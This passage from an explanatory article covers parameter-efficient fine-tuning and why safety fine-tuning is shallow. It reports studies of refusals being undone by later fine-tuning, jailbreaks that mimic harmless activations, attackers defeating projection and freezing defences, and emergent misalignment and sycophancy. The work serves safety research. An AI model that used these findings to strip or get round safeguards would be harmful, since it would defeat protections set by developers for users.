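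Rules that need little compute do almost as well, however. GoRA, which takes its ranks and starting directions from gradients, matches the mapped ranks to within noise on the newer model and trails them by 1.4 points on the older one. On the coding test, the two methods are less than a point apart on both models. LoRA+ also matches the mapped ranks on both models, although it keeps all the ranks equal and only uses a higher learning rate for B than for A. A better learning rate could therefore have provided much of what careful allocation gained over plain LoRA.

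Plain LoRA wasn't short of rank here either, since doubling its rank everywhere added only 1.3 points on the newer model and 2.6 on the older one. The comparison also doesn't test adapters on the MLPs, the most obvious alternative placement. All the adapters are on attention matrices, and the map doesn't include the MLPs.

Two results support the map. When the starting directions were the same, allocating ranks by the network score alone worked better than allocating them by the gradient measure alone, and the ranks differed between mathematics and code. But the links reflect any change in a later output, whether or not it affects the answer, so the map may favour matrices that every task needs. Using the code map to allocate ranks for mathematics would test this.

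### What a practitioner can predict today

The safest prediction is that in RL on problems with checkable answers, a low-rank adapter on all the weight matrices will very probably match full fine-tuning if its learning rate is tuned. The evidence comes from several models, but nearly all of it is on mathematics. It is almost as safe to predict that adapters of the usual ranks will fall behind full fine-tuning when a model has to absorb billions of tokens of new material.

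Between these extremes, a developer can start by estimating the rank from a count of tokens. For example, 20,000 worked solutions of 500 tokens each contain 10 million tokens and at most about 10 million bits, which a rank-2 adapter on Llama-3.1-8B could hold in principle. Given the results on code, choosing a rank that low would be rash. Biderman and colleagues recommend a rank of 256 when memory allows. Thinking Machines concedes that "we can't yet make accurate forecasts" of exactly when adapters match full fine-tuning.

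Adapters on the MLPs are likely to work better than adapters on attention alone, and I expect this to hold for most supervised tasks.

 

Predictions about individual layers deserve much less confidence. Using a map of the model to set adapter ranks may score a few points higher than using equal ranks, but a gradient-based rule or a better learning rate may improve the score nearly as much. A developer with half an hour to spare should probably tune the learning rate first, then add adapters to the MLPs, and only then consider mapping the connections.

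## In what sense safety fine-tuning is shallow, and what that predicts

Developers also fine-tune models to refuse harmful requests and behave acceptably. This safety fine-tuning uses the same methods as other fine-tuning, mainly SFT, RL and DPO. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) report in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* that later fine-tuning can weaken the refusals, even when the new training data contains nothing harmful.

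Researchers often explain this by calling safety fine-tuning shallow. They use the word in at least four senses, and each suggests a different place for protective training to act.

| What "shallow" can mean | What protective training should then do |
|---|---|
| Training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer | Train on later tokens too, or keep the first ones stable |
| The model's old abilities remain intact underneath | Remove the abilities instead of blocking them |
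| A few weights or directions carry the change | Train or protect those |
| A few layers do the work | Freeze those layers |

Safety fine-tuning can be shallow in one sense and not in another. For example, it could change only the first few tokens of an answer but alter every layer of the network to do so.

### The first few tokens

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared chat models with their base models. On a set of harmful requests, Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Starting the base model's answers with a refusal phrase and letting it write the rest reduced the share of harmful answers from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. The base model had no safety training, but pretraining had taught it how a refusal usually continues.

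Training can therefore make a model look safe by changing little more than its opening words. To see whether this had happened, they measured how much the two models' predictions differ at each position in a harmful answer. The measure was the KL divergence, where p is the chat model's probability for a token and q is the base model's:

KL divergence = sum over all tokens of p × log(p/q)

The divergence between the base and safety-tuned models' next-token predictions is zero where the predictions agree. For both Llama and Gemma, it was much higher at the first few tokens than later.

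The probability of a whole answer shows why this is a weakness:

P(harmful answer) = P(harmful opening) × P(the rest, given that opening)

Suppose that before safety training, a model starts a harmful answer with probability 0.5 and completes one it has started with probability 0.8, so it produces a full harmful answer with probability 0.4. Training can reduce that to 0.0008 just by cutting the first probability to 0.001. The model would still complete 80% of the harmful answers it starts.

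The first of two remedies Qi and colleagues tried was to train Llama-2-7B-Chat further on 256 harmful requests. Half the time, the training answer began with up to 100 harmful tokens and then turned into a refusal. They mixed in ordinary instructions to keep the model useful. When an answer began with five harmful tokens, the original model continued harmfully 42.1% of the time and the retrained model 2.8%. With 40 harmful tokens, the figures were 57.0% and 4.5%. On a general test of usefulness, the model's win rate against an older model fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%. The retrained model also lost less safety than the original when later fine-tuned on harmless data, but fine-tuning on deliberately harmful data could still make it unsafe.

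The second remedy acts during later fine-tuning. It multiplies each token's ordinary gradient by a weight:

weight = 2 / (1 + e^(βd))

Here d is the amount by which fine-tuning has raised the token's log probability, and β sets how strongly the method resists the change. Qi and colleagues used a β of 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. If fine-tuning has made a token about seven times as likely (d = 2), the weight is 0.04 for the second to fifth tokens and 0.90 for later ones, so learning almost stops near the start of the answer and continues nearly as usual after that.

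After ordinary fine-tuning on summarizing conversations, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful answers to 23.4% of harmful requests, compared with 3.2% after constrained fine-tuning. The constraint lowered the summary score only slightly, from 51.7 to 50.1. On mathematics, it lowered accuracy from 41.7% to 37.4% and brought little safety benefit, because ordinary fine-tuning had hardly harmed safety there. In three deliberate attempts to undo the safety training, the constraint kept the share of harmful answers below 11%, far lower than with ordinary fine-tuning. This protection works only if the developer controls the later training run, since anyone who trains their own copy can leave the constraint out.

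Neither remedy involves choosing which weights to train. A model uses the same weights to generate its first token and its hundredth, so a change in its opening words can come from any layer. Knowing that safety training is shallow in this sense helps a developer choose training examples and a loss, but it doesn't help them choose weights.

### Old abilities underneath

Like the wrappers that Jain, Kirk and colleagues found in small models, safety fine-tuning might leave harmful abilities intact. Lee, Bai and colleagues looked for this in GPT-2 medium in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024). They used DPO to train the model to prefer civil continuations over toxic ones. On prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, its average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

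Before training, certain MLP value vectors had been identified as making insults and swear words more likely. DPO barely changed these vectors. It made small changes to many neurons in earlier layers, which together shifted the residual stream so that the neurons with the toxic value vectors became less active.

The changes could be so small because of a peculiarity of the model. Most neurons are inactive on any given token, and an inactive neuron in GPT-2 has a slightly negative activation instead of zero. Suppose 1,000 neurons each have an activation of −0.1, and training moves each of their value vectors by −0.01 in some direction. The total shift in the stream is

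1,000 × (−0.1) × (−0.01) = 1

No single vector has moved far, but together the small changes may be enough to keep the toxic neurons from firing. When Lee, Bai and colleagues made those neurons easier to activate again, the toxicity score returned to 0.458, so fine-tuning had not removed the model's ability to produce toxic text.

DPO left the toxic neurons' weights almost unchanged, so the obvious prediction from a map of the original model, that training would act on those neurons, was clearly wrong. Training only those neurons might still remove the behaviour, perhaps more durably, but Lee, Bai and colleagues leave that experiment to others.

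Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, found that even the drop in the toxic neurons' activity explains only a small part of the effect. They trained four models with DPO, then gave the toxic neurons in each original model their post-DPO activations. This produced only 2.5% to 24% of DPO's reduction in toxicity. After DPO, slightly more than half of all the MLP neurons pushed towards less toxic text and the rest pushed the other way, with a modest net effect. Copying the activations of four large groups of neurons that pushed towards less toxic text lowered Mistral-7B's toxicity score from 0.507 to 0.138, further than DPO did (0.191). In Llama-3.1-8B, it lowered the score slightly less than DPO did (to 0.278, against 0.241).

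DPO's effect on toxicity is shallow in that the model keeps its old ability to produce toxic text, but the effect doesn't depend on only a few weights.

The ability to recognize harmful requests also survives later training. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) studied models with 3 and 7 billion parameters whose safety had declined after fine-tuning. Probes could still identify harmful requests with a score of 0.98, but probes for the decision to refuse did much worse than before. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that the internal signal of harm grows clearer as a model gets further into a harmful answer, although it is easiest to read at the special tokens that normally open the assistant's turn.

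This recognition seems to come mostly from pretraining. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, tested probes on three base models with no safety training. The probes separated harmful from harmless requests with scores of 0.907 to 0.944, where 0.5 is chance, compared with 0.946 to 0.976 for the safety-trained versions. Safety training connects recognition to refusal, so protective training should strengthen that connection, but these probes don't show which weights make it.

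### A change in a few directions

In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) examined how safety training makes that connection. They built an artificial language in which each request combines a task with something to perform it on, because neither part alone makes a request harmful. "Design a bicycle" and "give the history of bombs" are harmless, but "design a bomb" isn't. They trained small transformers to follow these requests, then used SFT, DPO or an unlearning method to make the models answer harmful requests with a special empty token.

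Fine-tuning changes an MLP matrix by ΔW = W_after − W_before. In the last two layers, the two examined most closely, ΔW responded strongly to harmful requests and hardly at all to harmless ones, and its output was in directions that the original matrix barely used.

In a small example, the first number in the input describes the topic and the second describes how harmful the request looks. The original matrix has the rows (1, 0) and (0, 0), so it copies the topic and ignores the second number. The change has the rows (0, 0) and (0, 1).

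| Request | Input | Output before | Output after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Harmful | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Harmful but disguised | (1, 0.1) | (1, 0) | (1, 0.1) |

The matrix now separates harmful requests from harmless ones, and later layers can use the difference to refuse. A disguised harmful request stays close to the harmless ones, so the model answers it. Jain, Lubana and colleagues found that successful jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around refusals, produced internal activations similar to those of harmless requests.

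They then tested whether ΔW really carries the safety behaviour by adding more of it than training had:

W = W_before + αΔW

With α above 1, the model trained with SFT resisted jailbreaks better and still handled harmless requests well. Llama-2 and Llama-3 models showed similar clusters of harmful and harmless requests, so the account isn't limited to the artificial language. But because the experiment takes ΔW from a finished training run, it supports a prediction about the effect of increasing that change, not about which weights training would change.

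The number of directions involved is also uncertain. *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment* (2025) analyses the effect of safety fine-tuning on activations as several perpendicular directions instead of one.

### Protecting directions and weights

If a model's safety depended on a few directions in its weights, a developer could keep later updates from disturbing them. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) describes several methods built on this idea. Safe LoRA uses the difference between the weights of an aligned model and its unaligned version to estimate the safe directions. When an adapter's update differs too much from those directions, the method projects the update onto them. AsFT applies a similar constraint at every training step.

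*AsFT* (2025) bases its case partly on a measurement in Llama-2-7B, where updates from harmful training were nearly perpendicular to the difference between the aligned and unaligned weights, regardless of the amount of harmful data. By itself, this is weak evidence, because unrelated updates would nearly always be perpendicular to that difference too.

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested the idea on five Llama and Qwen models. They took the strongest directions of the same weight difference, then projected later updates onto them, some from training on mathematics and others from training on harmful answers. If the directions were specific to safety, the projection should have affected the two kinds of update differently.

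Compared with random directions, the strongest directions made both kinds of update more effective, so the mathematics updates improved accuracy more and the harmful updates did more harm. In a test on mixed data, Ponkshe and colleagues removed these directions from the update. This reduced harmfulness but also mathematical accuracy, and it worked no better than removing random directions. The harmful updates also overlapped more with the mathematics updates than with the alignment change. These directions seem to be the ones in which a model learns easily, regardless of the task.

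Ponkshe and colleagues found no separate region for harmful prompts in the activations either. This result and the seemingly contrary one from Jain, Lubana and colleagues can both be true. For example, a probe can easily separate two clouds of points centred on (3, 1) and (1, 3), but both clouds spread over the same plane, so removing that plane would remove both.

Lee, Lee and colleagues compared a projection like Safe LoRA's with a control that simply shrank the whole update by a matching amount. The projection restored refusals better than shrinking did after ordinary harmful fine-tuning, but only as well as shrinking when the attacker had planned for the defence. They also found that removing the two strongest directions of the harmful update restored most refusals in four models after short training runs. This worked less well after longer or broader training, and an attacker could defeat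 it entirely. A warning system based on the update's shape flagged only three of the 14 failed repairs on Llama-3.1-8B.

Results for single neurons are more encouraging. In *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for rows and columns of weight matrices that matter for every harmful request in a sample. These made up less than 1% of the parameters. Training only them, on 50 examples of refusals, cut the average success rate of four kinds of attack from 65.5% to 2.0% in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 70.8% to 4.5% in Mistral-7B-Instruct, without harming general abilities.

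This shows that training only the located neurons is enough for a large improvement. But the main comparison is with a different kind of safety training, not with training an equally large random set of neurons. Since random sets have done well in so many other experiments, it isn't clear how much locating the neurons contributed. The score is also based on keywords in the answer, so it can't show whether training changed more than the model's opening words.

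Zhao and colleagues then reasoned that later fine-tuning damages safety because some safety neurons also serve general tasks. They predicted that protective training would preserve safety better if it changed only the safety neurons that don't. With this restriction, harmful answers after fine-tuning on GSM8K fell from 41% to 26% in Llama-2-7B-Chat and from 79% to 41% in Mistral-7B-Instruct. The prediction was right about the direction of the effect, but much of the damage remained.

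Freezing such neurons seems to offer even less protection. *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (2026) describes an earlier analysis in which freezing the neurons identified as safety-critical didn't generally stop later training from undoing the model's safety.

### Protecting layers

*Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) claims that a short run of layers in the middle of a model is mostly responsible for distinguishing malicious requests from normal ones. It proposes freezing those layers during later fine-tuning. In the paper's tests, this preserved much of the models' safety without hurting performance on the new task.

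In October 2026, Lee, Lee and colleagues ran a harder test of this remedy on six open models from four families, with about 8 to 14 billion parameters each. They first fine-tuned each model until it stopped refusing, then copied the original model's activations into it one layer at a time. Refusals returned abruptly at a depth that varied little between runs. They then froze every layer up to that depth and repeated the fine-tuning. As a control, they froze the same number of layers at the other end of the network.

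Freezing helped in four models when the training set contained a small amount of harmful data, as might happen by accident. After training on such data, Llama-3.1-8B still refused 74% to 92% of harmful requests, compared with 92% to 96% before, and it learned the intended task. With more harmful data, refusals almost disappeared in all six models. Lee, Lee and colleagues then repeated their search and found that the depth at which refusals returned had moved above the frozen layers. They also tested the layers that *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* had identified in four other models. Freezing those layers protected refusals no better than freezing the same number of layers elsewhere.

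The two papers don't necessarily conflict, because the original tests didn't use training data made up of harmful requests and answers. But the redundancy view predicts the later result. Training could still remove refusals by changing other layers, even though the original layers were a good place to restore refusals.

The location did matter, though. In all six models, freezing the located layers reduced the number of answers that a separate judge model rated unsafe. Freezing layers at the other end barely reduced it. Many of the additional safe answers contained a legal or ethical warning but no standard refusal, so counting only refusals would have missed this benefit.

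Small differences between remedies are less reliable, because Fraser and colleagues found that safety scores varied surprisingly widely when they made seemingly unimportant changes to the fine-tuning set-up.

### Shallow because of how developers train

All four kinds of shallowness could result from how developers train models, and need not be permanent features of safety behaviour. Qi and colleagues give this explanation for shallowness in the first few tokens. People who write example answers for SFT don't start with harmful instructions and then switch to a refusal. In RL, a model that consistently opens with a refusal rarely produces a harmful opening, so training rarely penalizes what would follow one.

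The gradient also concentrates the change on early tokens. If a model gives the correct next token a probability p, the gradient of the loss with respect to that token's score is p − 1. Suppose that before safety fine-tuning, a model gives "I" a probability of 0.02 as the first word of its answer, so the gradient there has a size of 0.98. Once the answer reads "I cannot", the model may give the next word of the refusal a probability of 0.97, which leaves a gradient of only 0.03. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) uses a related argument to prove, under certain assumptions, that SFT and DPO keep changing mainly the early tokens throughout training. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) likewise attributes the concentration on early tokens to the token-by-token loss that all the usual methods share.

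On this account, different training should produce deeper effects, and it does. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), a staged curriculum suppressed unsafe answers about three times as strongly as standard DPO in three models, raising average suppression between the 20th and 100th tokens from 3.3 to 9.0. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model that assesses a request before deciding how to respond. The effect of its training is spread over the assessment and peaks near the decision, not at the first few tokens.

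A deeper effect in this sense isn't necessarily a more durable one, as Qi and colleagues' retrained model showed.

The training objective may also determine how widely the changes spread across the weights. Lee, Bai and colleagues suspect that DPO made tiny changes everywhere because its loss discourages the model from drifting far from the original. Jain, Kirk and colleagues trained without such a term and found wrappers concentrated in later layers. Mukherjee and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt this conjecture, since removing similar limits from RL barely affected the share of weights that changed.

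Evidence about refusals may not apply to the rest of a model's behaviour. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that finding components responsible for refusal doesn't show that safety as a whole is a filter added at the end. Results from lightly trained models may also not hold for newer ones. Anthropic's *Persona selection model* proposes that training after pretraining mostly refines a character the model has already learned to simulate. But Anthropic notes that this training grew substantially during 2025, and is unsure whether the description will still fit models trained longer and more intensively.

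### Predicting changes in character

Researchers have had more success at predicting how training will change a model's character than at predicting which weights it will alter. Anthropic's *Persona vectors*, from 2025, describes directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits such as sycophancy, a tendency to invent facts, and "evil". According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a persona vector is the difference between two averages:

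v = average activation when the model shows the trait − average activation when it doesn't

A developer can use v to check a dataset before training on it. As *Identifying persona vectors allows AI model builders to edit out sycophancy* explains, the method compares the activations on the dataset's answers with those on the model's own answers to the same prompts. It then measures how closely the difference matches v. One simple way to write such a score is

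score = (average activation on dataset answers − average activation on own answers) · v

where v has length 1. Suppose v is (1, 0) and the model's own answers average (1, 1). A dataset that averages (3, 1) scores 2, so training on it should strengthen the trait. A dataset that averages (1, 4) scores 0, even though it differs more from the model's own answers.

According to the paper's abstract, changes in character after fine-tuning were strongly correlated with shifts along these vectors. Steering the model's activations along the vectors, during or after training, reduced unwanted changes. The vectors could also flag whole datasets and single examples that would cause such changes. This flagging is a forecast, because the score it uses is available before fine-tuning begins. It works only for traits that someone has thought to look for, and it doesn't show which weights will produce the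 shift.

The same gap appears in emergent misalignment, where fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad answer makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects too. Several groups studied this in 2025, and very small adapters can be enough to cause it. The persona vectors paper cites a 2025 finding that shifts along linear "misaligned persona" directions mediate the effect. If a model's answers on many subjects depend on one such direction, a shift along it would change them all, which would help explain why such a small update can affect behaviour so broadly.

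If a small adapter causes this change, the weights it modifies are sufficient to produce it, but other weights may also be able to move the model along the same direction. Freezing the matrix the adapter changed would therefore be a poor safeguard unless experiments showed that training the remaining weights couldn't produce the same shift.
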